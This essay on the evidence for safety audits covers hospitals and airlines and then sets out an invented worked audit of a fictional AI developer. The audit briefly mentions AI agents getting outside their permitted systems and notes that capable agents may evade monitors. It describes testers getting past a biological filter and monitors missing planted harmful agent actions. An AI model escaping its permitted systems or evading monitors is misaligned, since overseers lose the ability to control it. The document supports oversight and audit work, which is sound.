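*Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals* (Lam, Figueroa and colleagues, 2018) compared 3,337 accredited hospitals with 1,063 that state inspectors had reviewed instead. Among more than 4.2 million patients over 65, death rates were no different, and accredited hospitals had only slightly fewer readmissions, Crist reported for Reuters Health. The accredited hospitals should have had an advantage, because they tend to be the big, wealthy ones, as Ashish Jha, one of the researchers, said in remarks reported by Advisory Board (2018).

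However, both groups had been assessed, so the study provides little evidence about whether uninspected hospitals would be worse, and more about whether private accreditation adds anything to state inspection. Pellegrini (2019), in *Study on value of accreditation falls flat on methodology, patient focus*, objects instead that researchers should measure the outcomes accreditation is designed to improve. This is partly fair, but a scheme is unlikely to fail an evaluation if its defenders can choose the outcomes afterwards.

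Reviews of the wider literature are more favourable. A 2021 review, *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare*, included 24 studies of patient outcomes, of which 15 found a benefit, five found no benefit and none found harm overall. This count gives a weak comparison of rich hospitals with poor ones the same weight as a carefully designed study, and journals may be less willing to publish null results. A newer study, *Hospital Accreditation Type and Patient Safety Outcomes* (2026), compared hospitals under two rival accreditors on 24 outcomes and found a significant difference in one, deaths from heart failure. With 24 independent tests, chance alone would produce at least one such difference about 70 per cent of the time, so hospitals seem to do about equally well under either accreditor.

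### Airlines on and off the IOSA registry

Airlines that have passed the IOSA audit had 0.98 accidents per million flights in 2025, compared with 2.55 for other airlines, according to IATA (2026), the association that runs the audit. The gap is too large to be due to chance. Audited airlines had 30 of the year's 51 accidents, but the rates imply that they made about four-fifths of the flights.

IATA's *Fact Sheet Safety* presents comparisons like this as showing "the positive results of IOSA". But these are raw rates, not adjusted for where an airline flies, what aircraft it uses or how strict its national regulator is. Cyprus Mail's *Flying remains the safest form of long distance travel* (2026) reported that Africa had 7.86 accidents per million flights in 2025, six times the world average. African and European airports differ in many ways besides audits.

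In a made-up example, the audit has no effect, and every airline has 0.9 accidents per million flights in easy conditions and 5 in hard ones. If audited airlines make 2 per cent of their flights in hard conditions and the others make 40 per cent, their overall rates are 0.98 and 2.54, almost exactly the published gap. The real audit may well prevent accidents, but we can't tell from these figures. An airline that loses its place on the registry also moves into the other group, so its later accidents are counted there. A more informative study would follow each airline for several years before and after its first audit and compare it with airlines in the same region that joined later.

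### Why injury rates say little about disasters

Most of the injuries counted in the workplace studies are cuts, falls and crushed fingers. A chemical plant can prevent many of these with gloves, handrails and machine guards, but these measures won't fix a stuck relief valve. Before the explosion at Texas City, BP's managers had taken improving injury rates as a sign that their American refineries were under control. A company that is careful about handrails may also be careful about valves, so injury rates are evidence of how well it prevents major accidents, but only weak evidence.

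The frequency of accidents and the harm they cause can move in opposite directions. IATA's accident rate fell from 1.42 to 1.32 per million flights between 2024 and 2025, while its measure of the risk of dying on a flight nearly tripled, from 0.06 to 0.17. Two crashes caused more than three-quarters of the deaths in 2025.

Disasters are too rare for a count of them to show whether assessed organisations are safer. Suppose a disaster strikes one site in 1,000 each year. Researchers who watch 100 sites for ten years should expect one disaster, or half a disaster if assessment halves the risk. In either case, they will probably see none or one.

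| Who is watched for ten years | Yearly risk at each | Expected disasters | Chance of seeing none | Chance of seeing none if assessment halves the risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 sites | 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 37% | 61% |
| 6 AI developers | 1 in 1,000 | 0.06 | 94% | 97% |
| 6 AI developers | 1 in 100 | 0.6 | 55% | 74% |

Researchers would need about 45 disasters among unassessed sites and 23 among the same number of assessed ones to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a halved risk at the usual 5 per cent significance level. That would take about 45,000 years of operation in each group, or 900 years with 50 sites per group. Injuries are much easier to study. Johnson and colleagues' figures imply about 27 serious injuries per workplace over five years, so 100 similar workplaces would produce more than 5,000 in ten years.

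It is even harder to tell whether audits make AI developers safer than the table suggests. The table treats developers' risks as independent, but developers use similar methods and may share a blind spot. There may also be no comparison group, because Illinois's audit duty will begin on the same day for every large developer that already qualifies. Finally, measuring whether audits prevent catastrophes would mean waiting for catastrophes to happen, which nobody wants to do.

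### What to count at AI developers instead

Chemical plants and refineries deal with this by also counting smaller events that can precede a disaster. An American industry standard, RP 754, sorts these events into four tiers, from large releases of dangerous material down to lapses in routine work, such as overdue inspections. At the plant with the 40 relief valves, managers could count how often pressure reached a valve's set point and how many valves failed bench tests. An AI developer could count similar things, though each count can be misleading.

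Incidents are the closest equivalent to injuries. They would include an agent getting outside its permitted systems, or a dangerous request passing through a filter. But a developer that improves its monitoring will find more of them. Suppose a company has 100 incidents a year and notices 20. After an audit it has only 50, but its new monitors catch 60 per cent, so it reports 30. The reported number has risen by half although the real number has halved. A company could also improve its record by looking less carefully. The California researchers avoided this problem by using insurance claims, which the inspectors did not influence. For AI, customers' complaints or reports from the victims of an attack might serve, although many incidents have no outside witness. The company could also run its new monitor over last year's stored logs, so that both years are checked in the same way.

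Late corrective actions are easier to count, and they show whether managers act on bad news. But managers often set the deadlines, so they can reduce the number of late corrections by allowing more time. They can also lower the rate by adding trivial findings that staff can close quickly. If five of 50 corrections are late, adding 50 trivial ones that are closed on time reduces the rate from 10 to 5 per cent. The number of models released while a major correction was still open would be harder to manipulate, as long as someone outside the company graded the severity of the finding.

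Safeguard failures found by outsiders are the most attractive of the three because they don't depend on the company's honesty, but the number found varies with how hard the outsiders try. If testers find 20 ways past a filter in 1,000 hours one year and 12 in 300 hours the next, the count has fallen by 40 per cent but failures per hour have doubled. The hourly rate is also doubtful, because testers find the easy weaknesses first and bring better tools each year. A developer may also have trained its filter against last year's attacks without making it any more robust against new ones. A fairer comparison would give testers of similar skill the same number of hours each year and include some attacks the company has never seen.

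Six developers are too few for a convincing comparison between companies, even with events this common, because any difference might come from their managers, products or customers. But researchers could apply the lottery to individual controls. Each developer would list its safeguards and safety procedures, an outsider would randomly choose half of them for detailed assessment, and a separate team would test all of them a year later. If 20 per cent of the unassessed controls and 10 per cent of the assessed ones failed, researchers would need about 200 in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Six companies would each have to supply around 67 controls across the two groups.

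Engineers who see their colleagues' controls being assessed may improve their own, which would make assessment look less effective than it is. The lottery would also have to exclude some controls, such as the main filter on biological weapons, which no developer should leave unexamined for a year for the sake of an experiment. It would therefore measure the effect of assessment only on controls that a developer can safely leave unexamined.

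## A worked audit of a frontier AI developer's safety programme

Larkfield is an invented AI developer with 3,000 staff and a public safety framework. Last year it released four models and changed its safeguards 180 times. All names, dates, figures and test results in the audit below are invented unless attributed to a named source.

### The mandate

The safety committee of Larkfield's board commissions the audit under a law that, like the Illinois act, requires one every year. Under the law, the auditor mainly checks whether the company kept its promises. The committee also wants to know whether the promises are good enough and whether the safeguards work, so it writes all three questions into the contract.

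The audit covers the twelve months before it starts, called the review year, and every model in use that year, including one that only staff use. It deals with biological weapons, cyberattacks, AI agents that act against the company's instructions, and theft of models. It leaves out privacy and bias, so a good result would not be evidence about either.

The committee chooses the audit firm from three bidders. The firm has no other business with Larkfield, and its fee is fixed. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, similarly rules out other significant business with the company and any payment that depends on the findings. Larkfield must publish its reasons if it ends the three-year contract early. It can ask for narrow redactions, but the auditors control the text. If the auditors find an urgent danger, they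 must tell the committee's chair and a named state official within 24 hours.

### Turning the framework into 40 requirements

Larkfield's framework contains 31 promises. Five are too vague to check, such as "we may consult outside experts where appropriate", which the company could never break. The auditors list these five in their report and suggest rewriting them in the form "if this happens, we will do that", as Homewood and colleagues recommend. The other 26 yield 40 requirements.

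| Area | Requirements (invented) | A promise in the framework | What the auditors check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | 9 | "We test every model before release" | No. 4: The tested and released versions have the same digital fingerprint |
| Release decisions | 6 | "Our safety review panel approves each release" | No. 12: The panel signs its review before any customer can use the model |
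| Safeguards | 8 | "We control changes to safeguards" | No. 18: A second engineer approves each change after a test and before it goes live |
| Protection against theft | 5 | "We restrict who can copy our models" | No. 25: Every quarter, security staff remove access that people no longer need |
| Models that only staff use | 5 | "We monitor internal use" | No. 30: Monitors cover at least 95 per cent of what AI agents do on company systems |
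| Incidents and employees' reports | 4 | "We take concerns seriously" | No. 35: Every report appears in the next quarterly update to the board |
| Governance and publication | 3 | "We keep the framework up to date" | No. 39: The board reviews it at least every twelve months |

Six of the 40 requirements, including numbers 4, 12 and 18, are must-pass, so failing any one of them rules out a favourable conclusion on conformance. The auditors and the committee fix the list, the grading scale and the scoring rule before anyone looks at evidence. Larkfield's managers may correct misunderstandings but can't veto a requirement.

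### The team

Homewood and colleagues compared types of firm and found that none scored highly on both AI expertise and experience of compliance reviews. Larkfield's audit firm therefore supplies the lead auditor and three others, and hires the remaining eight from specialist organisations.

| Role | Skill it supplies | Days (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Lead auditor | Plans the audit, weighs the evidence, signs the report | 80 |
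| Governance auditor | Reconstructs release decisions from minutes and interviews | 70 |
| Records auditor | Draws samples and extracts data without the company's help | 60 |
| First testing engineer | Gets a model to show its full abilities | 60 |
| Second testing engineer, from another organisation | Does the same work separately | 60 |
| Biologist | Judges whether a test measures help with a weapon | 40 |
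| Hacking specialist | Judges the tests of cyberattack ability | 40 |
| Filter attacker | Looks for ways past the safeguards | 60 |
| Security engineer | Checks who could copy a model | 50 |
| Agent-monitoring specialist | Tests whether monitors notice harmful actions | 50 |
| Interviewer | Gets nervous people to describe what happened | 40 |
| Quality reviewer | Challenges the grades without having met the company | 20 |

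The main audit takes 630 days, and the firm reserves another 100 for retests and follow-up. At $2,500 a day, the total is about $1.8 million. This is consistent with Brundage and colleagues, who estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an audit at their second assurance level costs $1 million or more. The two engineers, the biologist and the hacking specialist have 200 days between them for two sets of capability tests. Gomez and colleagues allow 100 days for one such set in a sample plan for internal auditors, so the allocation looks reasonable.

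Recruiting the team would be harder than paying for it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes the first two embedded assessments of AI developers. In the first, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's agent monitoring. In the second, staff from METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI, where they couldn't query the model involved and left much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. Even the six-person teams that later went into Anthropic and OpenAI were half the size of the team this audit would need.

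### Calendar and access

| When (invented) | Work |
|---|---|
| Weeks 1–3 | Read the framework; fix the requirements, grades and scoring rule |
| Weeks 4–5 | Hold the opening meeting; set up accounts; copy the logs; draw the samples |
| Weeks 6–12 | Check records, interview staff, repeat tests, attack safeguards |
| Week 13 | Send draft findings to Larkfield, which has five working days to correct errors of fact |
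| Weeks 14–15 | Review the grades |
| Week 16 | Hold the closing meeting; give the full report to the committee |
| Week 17 | Publish a redacted version, with the lead auditor's statement that it is fair |
| Months 5–12 | Check corrections; retest after major changes |

Charnock and colleagues would accept this calendar only as a stopgap. They want evaluators to work inside developers continuously and publish detailed reports at least every quarter. Larkfield's committee keeps the lead auditor and the records auditor on for a few days each month after the report. This costs far less but would miss a problem that appeared and disappeared between visits.

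The access list gives the team:

- copies of every version of the framework, the organisation chart and the board's papers on safety;
- direct, read-only access to the release system, the log of safeguard changes, test results and incident records;
- private interviews with 45 employees, without managers or company lawyers;
- the internal messages about each of the four releases, which auditors read on site;
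- all five models, with their filters on and off, on computers at Larkfield's offices that Larkfield's staff can't watch;
- monthly totals of the computing power each project used.

The team can run its tests without taking copies of the models away, so it doesn't ask to. Larkfield must give a written reason for refusing any of the team's requests, and the report lists each refusal. If a reason is inadequate, the auditors draw an adverse inference, a practice Brundage and colleagues borrow from financial auditing.

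Of the 3,000 employees, 260 can change a safeguard, run a safety test or influence a release. The interviewer picks 15 of them for their roles and 30 at random. If 26 of the 260 knew that colleagues were bypassing a control, the random group would have about a 97 per cent chance of including at least one of them. If only five knew, the chance would be 46 per cent. An interviewee who knew might also keep quiet, so the team opens a confidential mailbox to all 3,000 employees.

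### What the samples show

Because there were only four releases in the review year, the team examines all of them. The records auditor picks 50 of the 180 safeguard changes at random. For each, she opens the approval, reads the test result and checks that both came before the change went live, and she finds all 50 in order.

Suppose that nine of the 180 changes had broken the rule. The first would have escaped the sample with a probability of 130/180, because the sample left out 130 changes. If it escaped, the second would have done so with a probability of 129/179, and so on. The chance that all nine escaped is

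(130/180) × (129/179) × … × (122/172) ≈ 0.049

If nine changes had deviated, a sample of 50 would miss all nine just under 5 per cent of the time, so she can say with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than nine did. She can't rule out eight at that confidence level, because the sample would miss all eight about 7 per cent of the time.

Each change takes her half a day to check, so the sample uses 25 of her 60 days. She would need 81 clean records to bring the limit below five deviations, and 171 to be 95 per cent confident that there were none. Instead of enlarging the sample, she checks all the dangerous changes, the 24 of the 180 that touched the biological filter or the agent monitors. Seven were already in her sample, and she finds the other 17 in order too. Up to eight changes may still have broken the rule, but none of them touched those two safeguards.

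All this depends on the log being complete, so she compares saved copies of the live settings from twelve dates and looks for differences that the log does not record. She finds none, though she would miss a setting that someone changed and restored between two of the dates.

### A finding on two releases

The governance auditor compares when customers could first use each model with when the review panel signed for it. The panel signed for Models A and C several days before release and for Models B and D after release.

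| Part | Finding 1 (all details invented) |
|---|---|
| Criterion | Requirement 12, from section 4.2 of the framework, version 3.1: the safety review panel signs its review before any customer can use the model |
| Evidence | The release system shows that customers could use Model B from 14 May and Model D from 3 November. The panel signed on 20 May and 5 November. Four employees confirmed the dates in separate interviews |
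| Gap | Larkfield released two of its four models without a signed review, one for six days and the other for two |
| Cause | The release software checks that a review exists, not that the panel has signed it. Both times the head of product believed the panel had agreed verbally, but nobody recorded that |
| Consequence | On 20 May the panel required a stricter biological filter for Model B. Until then, customers had used a setting that the panel considered too weak. In the stored logs the biologist found three answers that the stricter filter would have blocked; none gave serious help with a weapon |
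| Grade | Major |
| Correction required | Larkfield makes release impossible without the panel's signature, and the auditors test this before the next release after Model E, which is due in month five |

The auditors grade findings as minor, major or critical, and reserve "critical" for a danger that still exists when they find it. The panel has since signed both reviews and the stricter filter is in place, so the auditors grade this finding "major".

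Larkfield argues for "minor" because the panel approved both models in the end. The quality reviewer rejects this. The panel reviews models so that it can stop or change a release, but customers had been using Model B for six days by the time the panel changed its filter. The same fault also affected half the year's releases, so it was not an isolated slip.

The team also finds two minor failures. Security staff removed unneeded access to models three weeks late in one quarter, and one of 14 employee reports was missing from an update to the board.

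### How the scoring rule changes the result

Larkfield met 37 of the 40 requirements. Whether it passes depends on how the auditors combine them.

| Rule (pass marks invented) | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One point per requirement, 85 per cent to pass | 37 of 40 | 92.5 per cent: pass |
| Must-pass requirements count five times | 57 of 64 | 89 per cent: pass |
| At most one major finding | One major, two minor | Pass, with a correction |
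| Every area must reach 85 per cent | Releases 5 of 6, theft 4 of 5, incidents and reports 3 of 4 | Fail in three areas |
| Every must-pass requirement met | Requirement 12 failed | Fail |

Under the area rule, the company fails partly for the wrong reasons. Release decisions score 83 per cent, protection against theft 80 per cent, and incidents and reports 75 per cent. The missing report therefore looks worse than the two unsigned releases, but only because the framework contains fewer checkable promises about incidents and reports than about release decisions.

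The committee chose the must-pass rule in week three, so the result is non-conformance. If the choice had still been open in week 15, Larkfield's managers could have made a reasonable-sounding case for any of the first three rules.

### The conclusion

The team also tested how well the safeguards work. The filter attacker spent 300 hours on the biological filter and got past it once. Larkfield closed the gap, and she confirmed that the repair held. The monitoring specialist planted 60 harmful actions among the ordinary work of the company's AI agents, and the monitors missed 12 of them. The report's conclusion has one sentence for each question:

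Larkfield met 37 of the 40 requirements drawn from its safety framework but did not conform overall, because it released two of its four models before the safety review panel had signed the required review. The auditors judged the framework adequate to manage the biological and cyber risks of those four models if Larkfield followed it. However, they judged that it does not adequately cover models that only staff use, because it requires no tests before staff begin using them. On the effectiveness of the safeguards, the auditors have moderate confidence in the biological filter, which one skilled attacker got past once in 300 hours before Larkfield repaired it. They have little confidence in the monitors on the company's AI agents, which missed 12 of 60 planted actions.

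The sentence on adequacy is the least certain of the three because a different biologist might reasonably want a lower threshold, whereas another team could repeat the comparison of dates behind the first sentence and the tests behind the third. The report therefore gives the biologist's reasons and notes that the hacking specialist would have preferred a stricter test for cyberattacks. At this assurance level, the auditors also assume that Larkfield isn't actively deceiving them.

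### A stronger model in month five

In week 20 Larkfield releases Model E, the first of its models to cross the framework's lower threshold for biological risk. The company also replaces the biological filter in all its products. The audit report, published three weeks earlier, had listed both as changes after which some of its conclusions would no longer apply.

| Conclusion (invented) | After the release | What the auditors do |
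|---|---|---|
| Larkfield met 37 of 40 requirements | Stands, as a statement about the review year | Nothing |
| It released two models before the panel signed | Stands, and the finding stays open | Check the date of the panel's signature for Model E |
| Fewer than nine of 180 safeguard changes deviated | Stands for the review year | Read every change made for Model E |
| The company's capability tests were sound | Stands for Models A to D, never covered Model E | Repeat the biological and cyber tests on Model E |
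| The framework is adequate for biological and cyber risks | Lapses for the company as a whole, because no earlier model had crossed the threshold | Judge whether the stronger safeguards required above the threshold are enough |
| Moderate confidence in the biological filter | Lapses for every model, because Larkfield replaced the filter | Attack the new filter for 150 hours |
| Little confidence in the agent monitors | Stands until better evidence replaces it | Repeat the planted actions with Model E |
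| Only authorised staff can copy the models | Stands if storage and permissions are unchanged | Compare the settings, which takes one day |

When Larkfield releases a new model, the auditors' good conclusions lapse at once, but the bad ones stand. Confidence in the old filter is little evidence that the new one works. The bad conclusion about the monitors still stands because there is no reason to think that a stronger model made them better, and a more capable agent may find it easier to evade them. If bad conclusions also lapsed at each release, Larkfield could remove them every three months by releasing another model.

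The filter is also an example of why the auditors need to know about every major change around a release. The evidence about the older models' protection was out of date even though the models hadn't changed.

Five members of the team retest Model E over six weeks, using 70 of the reserved days. Larkfield had told the auditors about the release only four weeks ahead, so their results arrive two weeks after customers get the model. During those two weeks, the audit's public page lists the conclusions on adequacy and the filter as lapsed. The committee requires six weeks' notice and the retest results before it approves any later release.

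The biologist judges the stronger safeguards sufficient on paper, but the attacker gets past the new filter twice in 150 hours. The auditors can reinstate their conclusion that the safeguards are adequate on paper, and extend it to Model E. Their conclusion about the filter stays lapsed until Larkfield has fixed both gaps and the attacker has tried again to get past it.

### Following the correction to closure

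In week 11, as soon as she is sure of the dates, the governance auditor tells Larkfield about the unsigned releases. Two days later the company stops product managers from releasing a model alone and requires the head of safety to confirm the panel's signature by hand. This stopgap works for Model E, which the panel signs three days before release.

After the report, the committee makes the head of engineering responsible for the permanent repair. In month six he reports that the release software now blocks any model without a signature. The records auditor tries to release a dummy model in eight ways. The software blocks seven attempts, but the eighth succeeds through a route meant for urgent repairs. The finding stays open, and the committee learns why. In month seven the company closes that route, and all eight attempts fail.

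Larkfield releases two more models, in months eight and eleven, both with the panel's signature. With Model E, that makes three signed releases in a row. If each release still had an even chance of going ahead unsigned, three in a row would be signed by luck one time in eight. Five in a row would lower that chance to 3 per cent, but at four releases a year that would take about 15 months. The auditors therefore rely mostly on the eight attempts to break the control and treat the three releases as supporting evidence.

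They also check whether the pressure to release has shifted to another part of the process. The panel had signed for Model E only one working day after receiving the last test results, compared with six for Model A. Once the software requires a signature, a hurried manager has more reason to press the panel to sign without reading. The committee now gives the panel at least five working days for each review, and the panel had seven for the release in month eleven.

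The lead auditor closes the finding at the end of month eleven, after the quality reviewer has read the evidence. Larkfield publishes a short account of the failed first repair and its correction, in keeping with Charnock and colleagues' recommendation of public progress reports. The finding on the agent monitors remains open and goes to the top of the list for the next yearly audit.

### A checklist for readers of such a report

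A board member or official will usually see only the finished report, perhaps with redactions. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that assessments may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on a developer's decisions. Readers can look for signs of these problems in the report.

| Look at | Sound audit | Empty audit |
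|---|---|---|
| Scope | Names every model covered, including those only staff use, and says what it leaves out | Examines one product and draws conclusions about the company |
| Criteria | Lists the requirements and the framework's version, fixed before the evidence came in | Refers to "best practice" |
| Assessors | Gives names, skills, days worked and financial ties | Gives the name of a well-known firm |
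| Access | Lists refusals and how they affected the conclusions | Relies on staff the company selected and does not say so |
| Samples | Says who chose the records, how many, and what a clean sample could have missed | Mentions "a selection of records" |
| Tests | Reports the hours spent, the methods and the failures | Repeats the company's own results |
| Conclusion | Separates conformance, adequacy and effectiveness, and says which changes would end each | Gives one score |
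| Corrections | Shows an owner, a deadline and a retest for each serious finding, including last year's | Says that managers have accepted the recommendations |

A report can be sound even if the assessor had limited access, as long as the assessor says so and readers can give the conclusions less weight. The number of findings is a poor guide, since a report could list 30 that all concern late paperwork.

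Gomez and colleagues suggest that auditors look for documented cases in which the safety framework stopped or changed a release. A board member can likewise ask what the audit has changed. As a result of Larkfield's audit, managers can no longer release a model without the panel's signature, and the committee now waits for the retest before approving one.
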